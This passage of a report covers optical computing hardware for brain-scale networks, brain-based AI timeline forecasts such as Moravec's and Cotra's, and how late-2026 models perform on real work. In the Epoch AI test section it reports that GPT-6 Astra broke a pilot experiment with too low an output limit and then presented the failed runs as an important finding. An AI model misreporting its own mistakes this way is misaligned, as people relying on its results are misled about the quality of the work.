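Engineers have dealt with precision better than with conversion. A matrix core can distinguish only a limited number of brightness levels, so on a scale that runs to 100, a block of numbers all below 0.1 would be almost indistinguishable from zero. Lightmatter divides each block by its largest value before the calculation and multiplies the result by that value afterwards.

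Reading out the sum also loses precision. The largest possible sum of 128 products is far larger than a typical one, so a converter whose range covers it will miss small differences between typical sums. Lightmatter amplifies the signal before conversion. Amplifying it eightfold recovers three bits of precision but may cut off the largest sums.

Other teams trade speed for precision. In a single measurement, Meyer and colleagues' processor had an error of about 19% and classified 91% of handwritten digits correctly. Averaging four measurements reduced the error to 11% and raised the accuracy to 98%. More averaging couldn't reduce the error below about 3%, because the weights weren't set exactly. Lightelligence reaches an average precision of 7.61 bits on PACE by looking up the right control setting for every weight and regulating the chip's temperature.

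Judging by measurements from rats, synaptic weights probably need less precision than this, so limited precision is unlikely to stop an optical machine from running a brain-sized network.

### The non-linear step

Beams of light normally pass through each other without effect, so one beam can't easily switch another the way one transistor switches another. In some materials, though, intense light changes how fast light travels, which shifts the light's phase. In one experiment that Brunner and colleagues describe, this shift reached about 160 radians, or 25 full cycles of the wave. Shifts that large require powerful laser pulses and long or specially made fibres. A later experiment used a shift of only 0.3 radians, but its network had only 20 neurons.

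Most designers, including Lightelligence and Microsoft, leave the non-linear step to electronics. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes a 2024 design that performs this step on the optical chip itself, so the signals don't have to go to a separate processor between layers. Either solution is good enough for artificial networks because the non-linear step is a small part of the work.

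Updating the neurons makes up a much larger share of the computation in a spiking network. With Izhikevich's model, these updates take about 10^15 FLOP/s for a whole brain, and an optical matrix multiplier does not perform them. At the Rubin site's efficiency, they would use 143 watts, ten times as much as adding up 10^14 synaptic events per second.

### Where to put 10^14 weights

Optical components can't be much smaller than the wavelength of the light they control, and most are far larger. Ning and colleagues list their size, from micrometres to millimetres, as a primary obstacle to larger machines. Suppose each weight sits in an element 10 micrometres square. Covering 10^14 synapses then takes

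10^14 × (10^-5 m)² = 10,000 square metres,

or about 140,000 standard 300-millimetre wafers. Present devices are larger than this. One of Lightmatter's cores measures 14 by 24.96 millimetres and holds 16,384 weights, so each weight takes up 21,300 square micrometres, including its share of the control circuits.

| Element | Area per weight (µm²) | Area for 10^14 weights (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter's core | 21,300 | 2,100,000 |
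| Zhou and colleagues' multiplying unit | Up to 6,400 | Up to 640,000 |
| 10 µm square | 100 | 10,000 |
| Neurophos's planned core | 25 | 2,500 |

Electronic memory for the same weights fits in five of NVIDIA's racks.

Microsoft's design uses the third dimension, sending light through free space between flat panels. Kalinin and colleagues expect a module about 4 centimetres across to hold 4 million weights. At that density, 10^14 weights would need 25 million modules with a total volume of about 1,600 cubic metres, which would fit in a large warehouse. But at the projected 800 watts per 100 million weights, they would draw 800 megawatts.

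Most of that power would go toward speed that a brain doesn't need, since the modules could update every synapse 2 billion times a second. If they ran at 1,000 updates a second and still used 2 fJ per operation, they would need only 400 watts. But the panels would still draw about 20 megawatts just to hold their settings, based on the power Anderson and colleagues assume. Phase-change materials could eliminate this draw because they keep their optical properties without power, but according to Liu and colleagues, these materials still switch slowly and wear out.

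The alternative is to build fewer elements and stream the weights through them from electronic memory. A machine with 10^8 elements, each 10 micrometres square, would cover only 100 square centimetres, but it would have to load a million different sets of weights in every one-millisecond time-step, or 10^17 weights per second. Reading them from memory would take 12.5 megawatts at the upper limit for Rubin, or 1.25 megawatts at a tenth of that, on top of the 1.2 megawatts for converting them. Even at the lower figure, the total is about 2.5 megawatts, roughly twice what the IPUs' measured energy use implies, and that excludes the energy for the optical computation itself.

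Slow control circuits make streaming harder still. Meyer and colleagues' processor takes 62 milliseconds to reload its 27 weights, although they attribute most of the delay to the control system rather than the optical devices. Designs that encode weights in light pulses can change them much faster, but the memory must then supply data just as quickly. With 256 × 100 channels, Zhou and colleagues' chip would take in 356 new numbers per pulse. At one byte per number and 128 billion pulses per second, it would need 4.6×10^13 bytes per second, more than twice the reading speed of a Rubin chip.

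The machine could save most of this by fetching a weight only when a spike arrives, as electronic simulators do. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, electronic chips would then use about 14 watts for the additions and 1.25 to 12.5 kilowatts to read the weights. Optical arithmetic could save at most the 14 watts, and converting the weights into light would use 1.2 kilowatts.

Lightmatter describes the same problem in ordinary AI work, where it says moving data now takes at least as much time and energy as computing. It also describes scalable memory as an unsolved problem. Neurophos's plans suggest the same difficulty, since its optical chip would come with 768 gigabytes of electronic memory. About 130 of these chips could store one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, but all of that storage would be electronic.

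These objections are much weaker for an artificial network that reuses each weight for thousands of requests. Neurophos is aiming its chip at this kind of work, specifically the stage in which a language model reads a prompt before answering.

### Light between electronic chips

Light is already widely used to carry data between electronic chips. Telecommunications companies have sent several wavelengths down one fibre since the late 1980s. Data centres use fibre for most of their longer connections, and Google has linked the processors in its AI supercomputers through optical switches since 2020. In 2025 NVIDIA announced network switches with the optical converters in the same package as the switching chip, which shortens the electrical path between them.

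Optical links avoid most of the problems of optical arithmetic. The light carries ordinary digital data, so the receiver only has to tell a one from a zero, and no non-linear step is needed. One modulator sends billions of bits a second, so its size matters less than if every weight needed its own. The link still converts signals between electrical and optical form at both ends, but it avoids the energy needed to charge a long wire.

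In the 2025 post that introduced its optical processor, Lightmatter said that today's problem is connecting millions of chips and that it was fully committed to solving it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Lightmatter's recent products are overwhelmingly for communication. One of them, the Passage M1000, is a layer that sits beneath the processors in a package and carries data as light at up to 114 trillion bits per second. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* says the company showed four racks of production hardware at a conference in late 2025.

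This bandwidth would remove a bottleneck in a brain-sized machine. With 10^14 synapses spread at random over 350 Rubin chips, and neurons firing at 1 Hz, each chip has to receive 4.3×10^11 bytes of spike data per second, about twice what its network connection can take in. The M1000's total bandwidth is 1.4×10^13 bytes per second, over 30 times what one chip needs, so it would be enough even if half of it is for outgoing data.

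It would save much less power. Together, the 350 chips receive 1.2×10^15 bits per second. If sending a bit takes 20 picojoules, a deliberately high assumption, communication uses 24 kilowatts. Cutting the energy per bit to 5 picojoules would save 18 kilowatts, about 2% of the 0.9 megawatts that the chips draw at full load. The machine would still need 350 chips to store the weights.

The gain is larger for a machine that runs faster than a brain. At ten times the brain's speed, every chip would have to receive 4.3×10^12 bytes per second, about 20 times what Rubin's connection can handle but within the M1000's capacity. Reading each weight ten times a second would use only about 15% of Rubin's memory speed, provided the program can arrange the weights to be read in long unbroken stretches. Communication would then be the tightest limit, and optical links would raise that limit without changing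 how the chips compute.

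## What hardware estimates say about when AI matches people

Many of the people who estimated the brain's computing power wanted to predict when machines would match people. They argued that the brain performs some number of operations per second, that computers that fast will be affordable by a certain year, and that AI will therefore match people around then. This follows only if suitable software also exists by then. Brain estimates provide no evidence for that, so forecasters have had to argue for it separately.

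### Moravec's case that software follows hardware

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, argued that AI programs improve at about the rate that researchers get faster computers. His evidence came mostly from robot vision. A computer running a million instructions per second could track a white line, and one running 100 million could guide a van along a road. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-made descriptions of parts of letters at ten million instructions per second, and could learn unusual typefaces from examples at 100 million.

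John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser in the early 1970s, disagreed. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

The economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's argument in a 1998 exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He asked whether, if progress depends on the speed of a typical researcher's computer, the field could advance faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Hardware and methods improved over the same decades, so Moravec's examples can't show how much of the progress was due to hardware.

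### The forecasts and the machines that followed

Moravec revised his brain figure and his dates several times. Kurzweil used a much higher figure in 1999. The table compares their hardware forecasts with what happened, based on the V100's price in 2020.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Expected machine | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors in about ten years, for a few billion dollars | Nobody built it |
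| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer in about 20 years | Supercomputers reached 10^12 by 1998 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 | $10,000 bought 10^14 in 2020 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer in the 2020s | $1,000 bought about 10^13 in 2020 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2×10^16 | A $1,000 computer by about 2020 | $1,000 bought about 10^13 in 2020 |

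The 20-year figure in the second row comes from Moravec's later recollection. His 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* said engineers could close the gap in ten years, which was about a decade too early.

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If it rose at that rate from 2020, $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second in about 2026, as Moravec expected in 1998, but not Kurzweil's 2×10^16 until about 2039.

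Moravec was wrong, though, to expect computers to have about one byte of memory for every instruction per second. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 10^14 synapses, and the roughly 3,000 V100 GPUs needed to store that much would have cost about $30 million in 2020.

The software didn't arrive with the first fast enough machines either. In 2008 the IBM supercomputer Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s, ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, and nobody knew how to make it do what a person does. Moravec had expected such a delay because he thought nobody would use a $20 million computer to do a person's work, and that human-like machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. But the cost of the hardware doesn't explain why nobody had the software to run on it.

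### From the brain's speed to a training run

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that treated the software as something companies would have to pay for in computing power. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when someone could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the model, it treats compute as a key bottleneck. The main calculation goes from the brain to a date in five steps:

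1. Take Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and allow ten times as much, since an artificial system may be less efficient than a brain.
2. Work out how many adjustable parameters a neural network running at that speed would have.
3. Estimate how many trials it would take to train that many parameters.
4. Multiply the network's speed by the length of a trial and the number of trials.
5. Find the year when a company could afford the total, counting better algorithms as extra compute.

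The fourth step is

training compute = F × H × D,

where F is the network's speed in FLOP/s, H is the number of seconds it has to run before it learns how well it did, and D is the number of trials. As an illustration, suppose F is 10^16 and the network has 10^14 parameters, with one trial for each. If a trial lasts one second, training takes 10^16 × 1 × 10^14 = 10^30 FLOPs. If a trial lasts a week, it takes 6×10^35.

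Cotra didn't know which trial length was right, so she gave weight to several. She also considered estimates that don't depend on trial length. One uses the compute a brain performs while growing up, which is 10^24 FLOPs (10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 30 years). Another adds up the activity of all animal brains over evolutionary history. Her combined forecast gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*.

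### What a tenfold change in the brain figure does

If the brain figure is ten times too low, the network has to do ten times as much computation per second. Training then takes ten times as much compute if the number of trials depends only on the task, or 100 times as much if the network also has ten times as many parameters and needs ten times as many trials.

The resulting delay depends on how fast "effective compute" grows, which combines the computation companies can afford with improvements in how efficiently they use it. In the 2026 retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that effective compute in Cotra's model had to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude from the 10^23 FLOPs used to train the language model GPT-3. Reaching that level by 2052 requires average growth by a factor of 2.4 a year. According to Alexander, Cotra assumed growth by a factor of 3.6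 a year, but her model has growth slowing in later decades. Measured using Epoch AI's data, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year from 2020 to 2025.

| Growth in effective compute | Delay if training takes 10 times as much | Delay if it takes 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 times a year | 2.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 3.6 times a year | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| 10.7 times a year | 1.0 year | 1.9 years |

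A brain figure ten times lower brings the date forward by as much as one ten times higher delays it. Replacing 10^15 with 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range, only doubles the delay, to about 11 years at most. Lengthening the trials from a second to a week would add about 15 years at the slowest growth rate. The brain figure's limited effect on the date also helps explain how Bostrom, whose figure was 1,000 times Moravec's, could still argue in the late 1990s for superhuman AI within the first third of this century.

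### Why Cotra's dates moved

Cotra brought her median forward to 2040 in 2022. In 2023 Tom Davidson published an updated version of the model that accounted for AI speeding up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's version with Epoch AI's growth figures and got 2030.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make each FLOP about 30% more useful every year, but the measured improvement was about 200%. Her main source compared programs that match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet, a halving about every 16 months, or a 68% efficiency gain each year. She then assumed slower progress, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet. Later research found that progress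 is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

Alexander thinks Cotra's estimates of how much compute AI would need have held up well, though he says this may have been luck. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that the model's elaborate structure made it hard to see that it depended on one or two simple assumptions, mainly Moore's Law, the steady improvement in chips. He also considered the algorithm forecast weak. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra used single values for such inputs instead of ranges. This is a serious flaw in a forecast that gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as 2030.

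### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) He argued that machines and brains use computing power so differently that the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to the amount AI needs. The requirement depends on which methods researchers know, and a new method can cut it suddenly. Alexander compares this with aeroplanes, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

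Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful because it helps set limits on when AI is likely to arrive. Yudkowsky had considered a similar defence in his own essay and granted that it had some merit. But he thought researchers would predictably find a faster route, so a late limit would be of little use in estimating the actual date.

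By 2026 no new approach had replaced training large neural networks, so the kind of shift Yudkowsky expected hadn't happened. Alexander still credits him with arguing that AI would come before the 2050s, either because neural networks would succeed quickly or because people would find something better.

The pace of algorithmic progress also supports part of the objection. Cotra's assumption implied that the compute needed for a given result would fall about fivefold over six years. At the measured rate of threefold a year, it falls about 700-fold. A requirement that falls this fast depends much more on the state of the software than on the brain.

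### How AI in late 2026 compares

OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on 100,000 GPUs for 90 to 120 days, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). If each GPU did 10^15 useful operations per second, a plausible rate for recent chips, the total is

10^5 × 10^15 × (8 to 10)×10^6 seconds ≈ 10^27 FLOPs.

That is 10,000 times as much as GPT-3 took, roughly the increase expected if training compute had grown fivefold each year since 2020. Heffernan also takes that growth rate from Epoch AI.

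OpenAI hasn't confirmed how many parameters GPT-6 has. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, a Chinese news report, cites a leaked figure of about 10 trillion, or 10^13. A model of that size needs 10^14 FLOP/s to write at the pace of speech and 10^15 FLOP/s to write ten times as fast. It needs less if it uses only some of its parameters for each word fragment, as many large models do.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Human brain |
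|---|---|---|
| Parameters or synapses | 10^13 (unconfirmed) | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| FLOP/s to run | 10^14 to 10^15, if it uses every parameter | 10^13 to 10^17 (Carlsmith) |
| FLOPs to train, or to live 30 years | 10^27 | 10^24, at 10^15 FLOP/s |

Moravec foresaw that large computers would train software and many smaller ones would run copies of it. He guessed that the training computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as the smaller ones. By these figures, OpenAI's training computers were at least 100,000 times as powerful as the hardware needed to run one copy.

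Models of this size can do a lot of skilled work on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small USB keyboard into a game console. There seemed to be no public instructions, so the model read the code of the keyboard's apps, worked out how to control its lights and knob, and wrote six playable games on the first try. Mollick defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 almost qualifies but still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says AGI has already arrived, according to Infobae.

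Epoch AI tested the leading models on its own staff's work, including research planning and graphic design. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which graders used the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, while employees would need to meet all of them. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit in a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then treated the failures as an important finding about the models under test. But Fable 5.1 had become so reliable at making basic charts that Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated the work.

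The November round covered six models, including two that had just come out. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

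### Whether this favours the lower brain estimates

Software running at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s does a good share of expert computer work. That would be surprising if such work required Thagard's 10^21 FLOP/s, or even 10^19. This is evidence against the highest estimates if matching a person means doing the same tasks by any method.

It helps much less in choosing between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. GPT-6 Astra handles hard problems by having one agent direct several others that test alternatives in parallel, so the compute behind a finished task can be many times what one copy uses. A hundred copies running at 10^15 FLOP/s together reach the top of Carlsmith's range. The tasks also leave out most of what brains do, such as controlling a body.

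The training figures are ambiguous too. GPT-6 Astra's training took about 1,000 times as much compute as a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use in 30 years. The brain may learn more efficiently, with help from what evolution built in. But if the brain runs at 10^18 FLOP/s, the two totals are equal. Heavy training may also reduce the compute a model needs to run. If so, the compute it uses to run understates what a system that learned the way a person does would need.

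The models' failures also don't show that they are too small. Misreading a badly configured experiment looks like poor judgement, which better training might fix without adding parameters. A model that met all of Epoch's criteria would show only that its own FLOP/s were enough for those tasks, which the brain might do with more or less.

### What optical hardware would change

In a forecast like Cotra's, optical hardware would mean more compute for the same money. A one-off tenfold gain would bring the forecast date forward by about one year at the growth rate measured since 2020, or by 2.7 years at the average rate her median implies. This requires the gain to apply to the whole cost of computing. If arithmetic accounted for half the cost and optical hardware made it free, the total cost would halve, bringing the date forward by about three and a half months at the measured rate.

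Energy savings could matter more if companies run short of electricity. Huang expects the next model to need 400,000 GPUs, which Infobae estimates would draw about 1.2 gigawatts. Heffernan cites a study that found the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improving by a factor of 1.34 each year. At that rate, a tenfold saving equals nearly eight years of ordinary progress.

Faster optical links could also make chips more useful without raising their FLOP/s. Epoch AI now rates chips by how many requests from AI agents they can serve at once, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, the total capacity of all AI chips sold grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while their peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). These capacity figures are theoretical,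 and in a test with one model a recent NVIDIA chip reached about half of its rated capacity. Still, a forecast that counts only FLOPs would miss these gains.

Better algorithms account for nearly half of the measured growth in effective compute, and optical hardware would affect them only indirectly, by letting researchers run more experiments. Optical hardware also wouldn't reduce the computation a given method needs or supply training data. Shainline's superconducting network could in principle run 30,000 times as fast as a brain, but its builders would still have to train it.
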